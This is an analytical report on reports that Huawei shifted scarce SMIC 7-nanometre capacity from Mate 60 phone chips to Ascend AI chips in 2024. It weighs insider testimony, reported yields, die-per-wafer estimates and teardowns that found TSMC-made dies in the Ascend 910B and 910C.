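# Huawei's reported shift of 7-nanometre chip capacity from phones to AI chips in 2024

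## What insiders told reporters in 2024

On 5 February 2024, Fanny Potkin and Julie Zhu reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (2024) that Huawei had slowed production of its Mate 60 phones to make more AI chips. Their sources said a single facility made the main processors for both products and could not make enough of them. The Mate 60, released five months earlier, had shown that China could make advanced chips under American sanctions. If the sources were right, China had so little capacity to make these chips that its best phone and its best AI chip were competing for it.

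### Wafers, yield and sanctions

Factories make chips on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. A factory prints a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, on each wafer, cuts them apart, discards the faulty ones and packages the rest as finished chips. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Factories measure capacity in wafers per month, and a wafer filled with AI chips can't also be used for phone chips. When yield is low, the factory needs more wafers to make the same number of good chips, which leaves fewer wafers for other products.

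The Kirin 9000S, the processor in the Mate 60 Pro, runs the phone's software and has a 5G modem on the same die. The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does the matrix arithmetic needed to train and run AI models in data-centre servers. Its die is several times larger than the Kirin's, so fewer fit on a wafer and each one is more likely to have a defect.

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a photosensitive wafer to print each layer of a chip. The factory repeats this 100 times or more, according to ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market in these machines. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and in SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, ASML's technology chief Martin van den Brink put their limit at 38 nm. The finest features of 7-nanometre chips are smaller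 than that, although "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of processes, not a length on the chip. To print these features with DUV, a factory has to split the pattern of one layer across several exposures and line each up with the last. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and can print such a layer in one exposure.

Ying-Wu Liu, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, told Gao and Wu (2024) that every extra exposure is another chance of misalignment or dirt. Their Bloomberg report, *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*, covers Chinese factories that use up to four exposures. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) compares 34 lithography steps with DUV to nine with EUV. That comparison needs care because it goes back to a forecast by van den Brink, a seller of EUV machines, in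 about 2014, years before any Chinese factory made such chips. The forecast survives in a forum repost of a news story, *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. Intel's Mark Bohr disagreed at the time that the 7-nanometre generation needed EUV, as eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* records, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips without it by 2018. The DUV route therefore works, but it is slower and more expensive than EUV and leaves more room for error.

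TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, once made Huawei's best chips, including the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and accounted for 14% of its 2019 sales, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Huawei could still pay foreign factories to make the chips it designed, so in May 2020 the department began requiring a licence for those chips if the foreign plant depended on certain American equipment, according to the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). Plants had until 14 September 2020 to ship chips they had already started. In July TSMC told investors that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it wafers after that deadline.

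The damage is clearest in phone sales. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 and told investors early in 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with a new 7-nanometre processor. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the processor using N+2, its second 7-nanometre-class process, which does not use EUV. Analysts close to Huawei's suppliers described a plan to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC's chips. Those phone chips alone were a heavy load for a new production line, without counting AI chips.

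### What Reuters' sources said

Potkin and Zhu attributed each claim separately, and the number of people behind it varies.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| One facility makes both Ascend and Kirin chips | Three people |
| Low yield has held back output | Two of those three |
| Huawei put Ascend ahead of Kirin and so slowed the Mate 60 | "The people", no number |
| Huawei is working on its yield and hopes the arrangement will be short | "The people", no number |
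| A government computing drive has raised demand for Ascend | Two of the people, and public tenders |
| The bottleneck also affects the MDC 810, a computer for cars | Two other people |

The headline claim, that Huawei decided to favour Ascend, has the loosest attribution, because the reporters did not say how many people described the decision. The article reads as though they were the same three people who described the shared facility. The hope that the decision would be temporary follows from the yield problem, because if more dies on each wafer worked, Huawei could go back to making phone chips without giving up Ascends.

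Demand is easier to check because much of it was public. Nvidia, the American chip designer, held 90% of China's market for AI chips until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, which pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. Beijing had a programme to expand the country's computing power, local authorities were announcing data centres, and buyers sought Ascend chips through public tenders. According to TrendForce, The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that large technology companies had also placed advance orders for at least 5,000 Ascend 910Bs during 2023.

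Potkin and Zhu found the Mate 60 constantly out of stock and buyers complaining online of month-long waits. A production cut or the phone's popularity could explain the shortage equally well. In the first two weeks of 2024, Huawei ranked first in Chinese smartphone sales for the first time since the end of 2020, according to the data firm Counterpoint. Without production figures, it is impossible to tell from the waits which cause mattered more.

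The MDC 810 runs driver-assistance systems and contains an Ascend chip, though Potkin and Zhu did not say which model. Five days before their report, five people described production problems with the unit in Reuters' *Chinese automakers hit by production issues with Huawei computing unit, sources say* (2024). Two of them said the carmakers Changan and Chery had complained to Huawei. One said an unspecified component of the unit was in short supply. Speaking on the record, Li Pengcheng, a vice president of Changan's Avatr brand, blamed "challenges in key component supplies" for delays averaging two weeks, but he did not name Huawei.

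The Chinese outlet LatePost gave a different explanation for the delay of one of the cars, Chery's Luxeed S7. According to a late-January summary by CnEVPost (2024), Chery was moving production between plants, the new plant was months from ready, and output at the old one had dropped from around 100 cars a day to fewer than 20. Two of Reuters' sources also recalled that earlier shortages of the MDC 810 had delayed another car, the Alpha S, which dates from 2021. Huawei clearly had trouble supplying the unit, but only the two people in the February report tied that trouble to the bottleneck in Ascend and Kirin production.

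### What they left out

Reuters' sources gave no figures for the yield, the number of Ascend or Kirin chips the facility made, or how many fewer phones Huawei made. They also did not say when the change began or who owned the facility. Potkin and Zhu's article mentions SMIC once, in a passage about the phone chip, where analysts suggest that Huawei may have made the chip with SMIC's know-how on adapted DUV machines.

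Other outlets named the manufacturer within days. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only real hope for homegrown AI hardware in volume* identified the shared facility as an SMIC plant and the process as SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre one, but otherwise followed Reuters. Heise's *Chinese chips* also named SMIC, but cautioned that nobody knew the quantities. The attribution was sound for the Kirin 9000S but less certain for the Ascend 910B. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studied the Ascend chip's technical documents, stated outright that Huawei had it made in mainland China and treated SMIC as the manufacturer, but wrote in a note only that the chip "is believed" to come from SMIC's N+2 line. The difference in certainty became important in October 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm TechInsights had found a TSMC-made processor in Huawei's latest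 AI chip.

### The Information's report of June 2024

The next detailed account from insiders, published on 25 June 2024 by The Information, a technology news site in San Francisco, was about the Ascend 910B. Reuters had reported the cut in phone production, and both Fortune (2024) and TrendForce's *Huawei Shifts Focus, Prioritizing Production of AI Chips over Mate 60 Series* (2024) credited Reuters alone when they repeated the story the day after it appeared.

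According to Quartz, which summarised the June report, unnamed people told The Information that Huawei had run into production problems in the preceding weeks. The machines on the line had been built for older generations of chips, and the harder work was causing parts to break down. Engineers struggled to work out which parts needed replacing, and Huawei and SMIC did not have enough spares to raise output. They had expected to soon reach about 500,000 Ascend chips a year, but that target now looked doubtful. Asia Times added that US officials had been urging equipment makers to stop shipping to SMIC, and that Chinese media had earlier put the 2024 total at 400,000 to 500,000.

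This account names SMIC, which Reuters' sources did not, and gives a different cause. Low yield means too many dies on each wafer are bad, whereas a broken machine reduces the number of wafers produced. The two problems can worsen each other, since a worn machine prints badly before it stops. But better process engineering alone would not fix a shortage of parts, so Huawei's hope that the arrangement would be short looks optimistic.

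The account of spare parts also fits what was already public. In October 2022 the United States barred American companies from supplying China's advanced chip plants with equipment, parts or maintenance. In March 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) reported that SMIC had made the Mate 60's chip partly on machines it had obtained before the ban from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, and that both firms had since begun to withdraw staff from China. Dutch and Japanese engineers, however, could still service many of the machines from their own countries.

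In September 2024 The Information reported that Huawei and SMIC had missed their target of making 2.5 million processors before the launch of Huawei's next phone, the Mate 70. It attributed the shortfall to limited capacity, productivity problems and the American ban on chipmaking tools. Asia Times, which followed the subject closely, relayed this account seven months after the Reuters report and said it "remains unclear" whether the companies had slowed Kirin production to make room for the Ascend 910B.

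### How much weight the testimony can bear

The claim that managers put AI chips ahead of phone chips deserves the most trust of anything in the Reuters story, because people inside Huawei or its suppliers would be in a position to know it. Three people described the shared facility, and Huawei declined to comment rather than deny the story. But Potkin and Zhu did not say where their sources worked, only that they were not authorised to speak to the press. Readers cannot tell whether the three saw the arrangement themselves or heard about it from the same colleague, or whether any of them stood to gain from a story about overwhelming demand for Ascend.

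The claim of low yield has broader support. In November 2024 an anonymous person told Gao and Wu that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines were plagued by poor yield and unreliable production, though this could in principle have been one of Reuters' sources. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, expressed a similar view on the record in late January 2024, when he told Bloomberg that without EUV "the yield is going to kill you". He was talking about SMIC's attempts to advance further, however, and his company sells the EUV machines. CSET drew on Huawei's documents, which list 20 to 25 active computing cores on the 910B, against 30 to 32 on the original Ascend 910. It suggested that Huawei had either switched off faulty cores or designed a smaller die to save scarce wafers, an argument that holds only if SMIC made the dies.

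The sources' accounts have two important gaps. They do not mention SMIC, and an insider who knows which product has priority may not know where every die came from. They also do not say how much Huawei cut phone production. "Slowed" could mean that it gave up one phone in twenty or half of them.

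## Reported yields and the cost of an AI chip in phone chips

Reuters' sources blamed low yield for the shortage of February 2024 but gave no figure. The Korean business daily ChosunBiz published the first one on 27 June 2024, and TrendForce reported it in English a day later. In November Reuters published one figure for the Ascend 910B and another for its successor, the Ascend 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. Daily Sabah's *US curbs bite, but Huawei aims high with 2025 AI chip plan* (2024) reprints the full story. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a higher yield, and TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises that report. A month later CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* disputed the Financial Times figure and added one for Huawei's phone chips.

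| Date | Chip | Reported yield | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 20% | ChosunBiz, relayed by TrendForce |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Reuters, from one person briefed on the results |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Reuters, from "the sources" |
| February 2025 | Huawei's "latest AI chips" | Close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | Financial Times, from two people |
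| March 2025 | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | CSIS, from industry sources |
| March 2025 | Huawei's phone processors | 50–70% | CSIS, no source given |

Most of the accounts are consistent with a yield of 20% in early 2024. The Financial Times' sources said the yield had been 20% about a year before they spoke, when Huawei was reportedly choosing between phones and AI chips. ChosunBiz reported the same figure that June, and CSIS's sources said the yield was still 20% in 2025. Only Reuters gave a different figure, 50% for the 910B. All of these figures come from unnamed people, some of whom may have been repeating a number they had read.

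CSIS's industry sources said outright that the Financial Times's 40% figure was wrong. They also said SMIC was short of the inspection and measuring tools that engineers use to find out what is spoiling their dies, which would keep the yield low. SMIC did get more of these tools from other Chinese plants, but the transfer finished only in the first quarter of 2025, too late to explain a doubling of the yield by February. Later estimates are also below 40%. The bank Mizuho put SMIC's yield for 2025 at about 30%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910*. Bloomberg reported roughly 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC's N+2 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

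### What counts as a working chip

It is unclear whether ChosunBiz meant that four in five of the AI chips had defects or that four in five were useless. The difference matters because an AI chip contains many identical computing cores, and if a defect ruins one, the manufacturer can switch it off and sell the chip as a slower model. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* compared several machine translations of the Korean and found both meanings. It guessed that 20% of the dies were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the others at lower performance, arguing that a total yield of 20% would make production financially unreasonable.

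That argument has two weaknesses. Tom's Hardware assumed that the 910B's die was only slightly larger than the first Ascend 910's 456 mm² die, but CSIS gives 665.61 mm², and a larger die makes a very low yield more plausible. The sources also disagree on what yield is financially reasonable. Reuters put the threshold for advanced chips at more than 70%, while the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line had turned its first profit at close to 40%, with a target of 60%. The threshold depends on what customers will pay, and Huawei's customers could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

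The two news organisations also defined yield differently. Reuters counted chips that leave the line "fully functional", while the Financial Times, as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, counted "functional" ones. CSIS suggested that the figures disagreed because the Financial Times' sources may have counted degraded chips along with fully working ones. If so, 20% and 40% could both be right. CSIS did not know how many dies were degraded, but wrote that Huawei's customers had little demand for degraded ones.

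CSET found four models of the 910B in Huawei's technical documents. The best originally had 25 active cores, which Huawei seems to have cut to 24, and the weakest has 20. Peak performance falls from 400 trillion operations a second in the best model to 280 trillion in the weakest, which also has half the memory. A die with 20 good cores can be used in the weakest model but not the best, so a quoted yield depends on which model the source had in mind.

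All four have fewer active cores than the first Ascend 910, which had up to 32. CSET left open whether Huawei had switched off faulty cores or designed a smaller die. CSIS measured the 910B's die as 46% larger than the original's, which counts against a smaller die. That doesn't prove Huawei switched off faulty cores, because it may have left out some cores to make room for the on-die memory they all share, which it enlarged from 32 to 192 megabytes.

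Reuters reported yields of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. If the 910C is two 910B dies in a package, SMIC should make the dies for both chips equally well, so the gap needs explaining. The 910C figure may cover the finished package. If half of all dies work and Huawei pairs them without testing, a quarter of the pairs will have two good dies. CSIS's sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would bring the total down to 19%. To avoid this waste, though, chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them. The 20% could also describe early samples, since Huawei had not begun mass production of the 910C.

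In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li compared the Financial Times' 40% with Reuters' 20% and concluded that the 910C's yield had doubled. That is doubtful, because the Financial Times' output figures show no 910C production in 2024. The 20% "a year ago" was therefore probably the 910B's yield.

### Testing the figures against each other

The Kirin 9000S and the Ascend 910B differ greatly in size, but if SMIC makes both on N+2, defects should land on them at about the same rate. That makes it possible to check one yield against the other. The simplest formula is

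Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one kills a die. Yield then drops exponentially as the die grows. The Ascend's die is 6.66 cm² and the Kirin's is 1.07 cm².

| Starting point | Defects per cm² | Ascend 910B yield | Kirin 9000S yield |
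|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend at 20% | 0.24 | 20% | 77% |
| Ascend at 40% | 0.14 | 40% | 86% |
| Ascend at 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 89% |
| Kirin at 70% | 0.33 | 11% | 70% |
| Kirin at 50% | 0.65 | 1% | 50% |

CSIS's two figures are inconsistent under this formula. An Ascend yield of 20% implies that 77% of Kirins work, which is above CSIS's range for phone chips. That range implies an Ascend yield of only 1% to 11%.

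CSIS's figures for TSMC fit the formula much better. CSIS put the defect-free yield of Nvidia's chips on TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020 at about 41.5%, and that of Apple's A12 phone processor at more than 90%. Nvidia's die was about 826 mm² and Apple's about 83 mm², so the formula gives a yield of 92% for the A12 based on Nvidia's yield. This only weakly confirms the formula, because CSIS described the two chips as having roughly the same defect rate and may have calculated one yield from the other.

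The comparison with TSMC casts doubt on the 50% yield Reuters reported. At the defect density behind Nvidia's 41.5% yield, a die the size of the Ascend would yield 49%. For half of its 910Bs to be flawless, SMIC would have had to match the defect density of TSMC's 2020 process while short of tools and spare parts. The 50% figure is more plausible if it includes chips with some cores switched off, or if TSMC made some of the dies.

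The formula is one of several possible causes of the mismatch in CSIS's own figures. Defects on real wafers tend to cluster, because a failing machine can ruin one wafer, or part of it, and leave the next clean. Clustering helps large dies, since many of the defects land on dies that already have one. A common alternative formula, Y = 1/(1 + A × D), assumes heavy clustering. Under this formula, an Ascend yield of 20% implies a Kirin yield of 61%, in the middle of CSIS's range. The breakdowns that insiders described at SMIC make clustering plausible, but nobody outside the company has the wafer data to confirm it.

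Spare cores could also narrow the gap. CSIS counted a die as fully functional if its defects did not harm performance, and a defect in a core that Huawei meant to switch off does no harm. Each core on the first Ascend 910 measured 5.7 mm², according to CSET. If the 910B has 32 cores of that size, they cover 182 mm² and leave 483 mm² where a defect is fatal. At the defect density that gives the Kirin a 70% yield, the Ascend's yield then rises from 11% to 20%. At the 50% end of the Kirin's range, the Ascend's yield reaches only 4%, so this explanation works only if the Kirin's yield was high.

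A third cause would lower the Kirin's figure. Some dies have no defects but run too slowly or use too much power, which is a bigger problem in a phone than in a server. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called this kind of loss the more important unknown about SMIC's process. But their evidence suggested that it was small. Chinese users who tested their phones reported little variation between them, whereas a chipmaker with many marginal dies tends to relax its standards, which makes its chips vary more.

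The three, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, were also the most optimistic about defects. Sources in China had told them that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice that of two of TSMC's newer processes. They called this number hearsay, but dismissed a rumoured yield of 10% as nonsense. The density implies a yield of 39% for the Ascend and 86% for the Kirin. The Ascend figure is almost the same as the Financial Times', but it dates from seventeen months earlier, when the newspaper put the yield at 20% or lower. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis had become more pessimistic. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described SMIC's 7-nanometre yields as poor, especially on large dies.

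CSIS's range for phone chips is probably a rough guess, because CSIS attributed the Ascend figure to a source but gave none for the Kirin. The best-supported yield for fully working 910B dies in 2024 is about 20%. The Kirin's yield could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to nearly 80%.

### How many phone chips one AI chip displaces

These yields can be used to estimate how many phone chips Huawei gave up for each Ascend. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the published figures. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has released such numbers.

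The first step is to count the dies on a wafer. A standard approximation is

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of the die, this time in square millimetres. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The result is 80 for the Ascend 910B, the same as CSIS's count, and 596 for the Kirin 9000S. It is slightly generous, because it ignores the lanes where the factory cuts the wafer. For the first Ascend 910, CSET allowed for those lanes and for the unusable rim and got 120 dies, where the approximation gives 124.

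At a yield of 20%, a wafer of Ascend chips has 16 working dies. At 50–70%, a wafer of Kirin chips has roughly 300 to 420. Each working Ascend die therefore takes up as much wafer space as 19 to 26 working phone chips.

| Ascend yield | Good Ascend dies per wafer | Phone chips given up for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 19–26 |
| 30% | 24 | 12–17 |
| 40% | 32 | 9–13 |
| 50% | 40 | 7–10 |

Even if every die of both kinds worked, one Ascend would displace about seven Kirins because its die is so much larger. The Ascend's low yield roughly triples that number. Better yields would have eased the two products' competition for capacity, as Reuters' sources hoped, but could not have ended it.

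Each Ascend displaces more phone chips if the Kirin's yield is higher than CSIS thought. At the 77% that the simple formula predicts, the number is 29. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, made a similar calculation in 2026 for a newer Kirin of 137 mm² and an AI die of 800 mm². It assumed a 70% yield for the phone chip, derived 12% for the AI chip, and concluded that a factory could make 30 times as many phone chips as AI chips. Huawei has since moved to smaller dies for the Ascend 950, probably for this reason.

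Each 910C displaces even more phone chips. It needs two good dies, and if a quarter of the packages fail, Huawei uses 2.7 good dies for each 910C it can sell. At a 20% yield, the capacity needed to make those dies could produce 50 to 70 phone chips. If Huawei sold another 20% of the 910B's dies as weaker models, each chip sold would displace half as many phone chips, though the average chip would be slower.

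SMIC's original target was to make 500,000 Ascend 910Bs in a year, according to a ChosunBiz report relayed by TrendForce. At one die each and 16 good dies per wafer, that would take about 31,000 wafers. CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, so the Ascends would use 13% of it. The same wafers could have yielded 9 to 13 million phone chips, enough for 15% to 22% of the 60 million phones that Huawei reportedly planned to sell in 2024.

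But the capacity figure dates from a year after the Reuters story, and the line was probably smaller in February 2024. Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that SMIC would not finish equipping its first 7-nanometre plant until mid-2024 and would then need several more quarters to reach full output. Making 60 million phone chips and 500,000 Ascends would take between 15,000 and 19,000 wafers a month. A line running at 20,000 could just about supply both, but if it ran much below 15,000, Huawei would have had to choose between phone chips and Ascends.

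It is less clear why Huawei would have chosen the Ascend. In 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that SMIC devoted a relatively small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips "just make better business sense". If so, a company that gives up about 20 phone chips to make one AI chip must either be able to charge a great deal for it or be under pressure to supply it. One of Reuters' November sources said Huawei would put strategic government and corporate orders first, which suggests pressure. These comparisons all assume that SMIC made the Ascend dies, since Huawei would not have given up any phone chips for dies made by TSMC.

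## What teardowns found inside the chips

Reporters relied on their sources for the claim that one factory made both the Ascend and the Kirin, but a laboratory can examine the chips directly. In a teardown, engineers remove the packaging, photograph the die and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Each chipmaker's process has its own dimensions, and dies often carry identifying marks, so a good laboratory can usually tell who made a chip and on which process. Comparing the chip with one of known origin helps. When SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a later Huawei phone processor, it also took apart a MediaTek chip from one of TSMC's lines for comparison.

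Teardowns are less reliable for dates. A code on the package may give the week of assembly, but the die inside can be years older. In late 2023 Huawei released a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, and some observers assumed that SMIC could now make such chips. The Canadian research firm TechInsights opened one and found that TSMC had made the processor in 2020, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. Laboratories also examine only the few samples they can get, which may all come from the same batch.

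### The phone chips

TechInsights announced its first results on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone after about a day's work. The die of the phone's Kirin 9000S processor measured 107 mm², 2% more than that of the older Kirin 9000, and TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. Early measurements showed a more advanced process than SMIC's 14-nanometre one, which TechInsights named as N+2. In 2024 the firm concluded that SMIC had also used N+2 to make the Kirin 9010, the processor in Huawei's Pura 70 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) traced the later Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 process, the successor to N+2.

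These results confirm half of what Reuters' sources said about a shared facility. In March 2025, CSIS described SN2, a plant in Shanghai, as the only one in China with an active 7-nanometre line. If SMIC made any Ascend 910B dies in early 2024, it almost certainly made them there, alongside the Kirins. It remains unclear whether SMIC made any, and how many wafers they took.

### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

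On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. The teardown report was not public, so Bloomberg relied on people familiar with it, and TechInsights declined to comment.

Both companies issued carefully worded denials. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had itself contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. That could be true even if TSMC had made the die for another customer. Huawei said it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Huawei had never held a launch event for the 910B, but its technical documents describe the chip, and the Chinese search company Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 in 2023.

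Bloomberg noted that nobody knew whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before it lost access to TSMC. The die could therefore have come from an old stockpile, as the laptop processor had. Within days, new reports made that explanation look much weaker. A Taiwanese official said TSMC had halted shipments that month to a customer whose chips had gone to Huawei, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). On 27 October The Edge Malaysia carried a Reuters report that named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. Two people said Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B.

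Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and said it had submitted a detailed investigation. Reuters could not establish how the chip reached Huawei. The public evidence against Sophgo is therefore the matching order and TSMC's decision to cut the company off. The evidence that Huawei ended up with TSMC's dies is stronger because, according to CSIS, a Taiwanese official acknowledged it to The New York Times. CSIS's own sources said Huawei had used shell companies to place the orders. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to prevent such orders with the Foundry Rule, which lets only approved companies order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC.

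### How many dies Huawei obtained

Later estimates put Huawei's supply of TSMC dies at enough for its whole AI chip business for a year or more, which suggests that the one found in an accelerator was not an isolated case.

| Published | Source | TSMC-made 910B dies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS | More than 2 million | Government officials |
| April 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | Its own supply model |
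| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | More than 2.9 million | Its own supply model |

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put Huawei's spending at about $500 million, all of it through Sophgo, and wrote that TSMC faced a fine of $1 billion. They wrote that the dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910C takes two dies, so these chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies. This is one way of dividing the stock, with no allowance for dies that failed.

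A weakness of all these estimates is that none of the sources said whether they counted every die TSMC printed or only those that worked. At TSMC's 2020 defect rate, only about half of dies this size would be flawless. Huawei could sell some of the rest as weaker models, but the number of usable dies could still be well below 2.9 million. The gap between the CSIS and SemiAnalysis figures matters less, since "more than 2 million" doesn't rule out 2.9 million.

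Even the lower figure is very large relative to SMIC's capacity. At a 20% yield, SMIC gets 16 good 910B dies from a wafer, so 2 million dies would take 125,000 wafers, or about six months of the 7-nanometre output CSIS reported for the whole company. Making 2.9 million would take nine months. The 125,000 wafers could instead have produced 38 to 75 million phone chips. Buying from TSMC spared Huawei most of the reduction in phone chip production that Reuters' sources described.

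### The 910C, and the search for a die from SMIC

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained an Ascend 910C and released its first analyses to subscribers. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the dies.

TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and not "a more recently manufactured die", according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. It said it had stopped making and selling the chips since then. TSMC had an interest in saying so, but the reply is plausible because Huawei could assemble new 910Cs in 2025 from 910B dies it had received in 2024 or earlier. The 910C teardowns are therefore much better evidence of how long the stockpile lasted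 than of who was making new dies in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 that the stock would run out within nine months, and Epoch AI modelled it as used up in 2026.

Huawei may still have had access to TSMC after Sophgo stopped supplying it. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that another intermediary was still supplying Huawei with wafers, but said they could not verify it. By September SemiAnalysis believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and a data-centre processor, which would free more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

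SemiAnalysis also made the broadest claim about the teardowns, writing in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies". It did not say how many chips there were or name the others. Nobody appears to have published a teardown of a 910B or 910C with a die made by SMIC.

An enthusiast known as Kurnalsalts published photographs of the original Ascend 910 and the 910B. They show the size of the 910B's die, 665.61 mm², and its number of cores, but not who made it. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article, calls the 910B "SMIC-produced" in its headline, but its text says only that SMIC "is believed" to have made the chip, and on N+1, the process before N+2. The article suggests that the 910B's die is much bigger than the original's probably because SMIC packs transistors less densely than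 TSMC, which would be wrong if TSMC made the photographed die.

CSIS used the same size, to the second decimal place, when it calculated how many dies SMIC gets from a wafer. But designers have to redraw a chip's layout for each foundry's process, so two foundries' versions are not identical. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* notes that the size of SMIC's version is unknown and suggests that it is closer to 700 mm². At that size, a wafer would hold about 76 dies instead of 80, too small a difference to change the estimates of how many phone chips an Ascend displaces.

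The lack of a confirmed SMIC die does not mean SMIC made none. CSIS's sources described SMIC's yield on the 910B in some detail, and SemiAnalysis, for all its emphasis on TSMC, counted dies from both companies in Huawei's output. How much the teardowns can exclude depends on how many chips the laboratories opened. If SMIC made a share s of the dies in circulation and laboratories picked n chips at random, the chance of finding only TSMC dies is

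P = (1 − s)ⁿ

If SMIC made a quarter of the dies, a sample of five chips would contain only TSMC dies about 24% of the time, and a sample of ten about 6% of the time. If SMIC made one in twenty, even a sample of ten would contain only TSMC dies 60% of the time. The samples were also probably not random, since chips bought together tend to come from the same batch. The teardowns are therefore good evidence that TSMC made most of the dies, but not that it made all of them.

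### Could Reuters' sources still be right?

Three people told Potkin and Zhu that one facility made both Ascend and Kirin chips. But SMIC made every Kirin phone chip from that period that TechInsights is known to have traced to a manufacturer, and TSMC made every Ascend 910B or 910C that anyone is known to have traced. Nobody involved has explained the conflict, so any explanation is inference.

The most likely explanation is that SMIC was making Ascend dies, but few of them worked. Failed dies take up as much of a wafer as good ones, so at a low yield SMIC could have used a lot of capacity to make few working dies. If it had set aside 2,000 wafers a month for Ascends in the six months around February 2024, a 20% yield would have produced 192,000 good dies. That is about 6% of the combined total from SMIC and TSMC if TSMC supplied 2.9 million, and a handful of teardowns could easily miss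 them. Yet the same wafers could have produced 600,000 to 840,000 good phone chips a month, or 12% to 17% of what Huawei needed to sell 60 million phones in a year, and Huawei would have noticed a loss of that size.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC struggled to start Ascend production and that Huawei used TSMC's dies in the meantime. SemiAnalysis puts the start of SMIC's ramp in the third quarter of 2024, at least five months after the Reuters report. SMIC may have been running trial wafers in February, since factories do this before a ramp to find out what is spoiling the dies, and Reuters' sources described a line with poor yield that Huawei was trying to improve. But trial runs usually take far fewer wafers than full production. If SMIC was only running trials, the Ascend is unlikely to have reduced Huawei's phone output by much.

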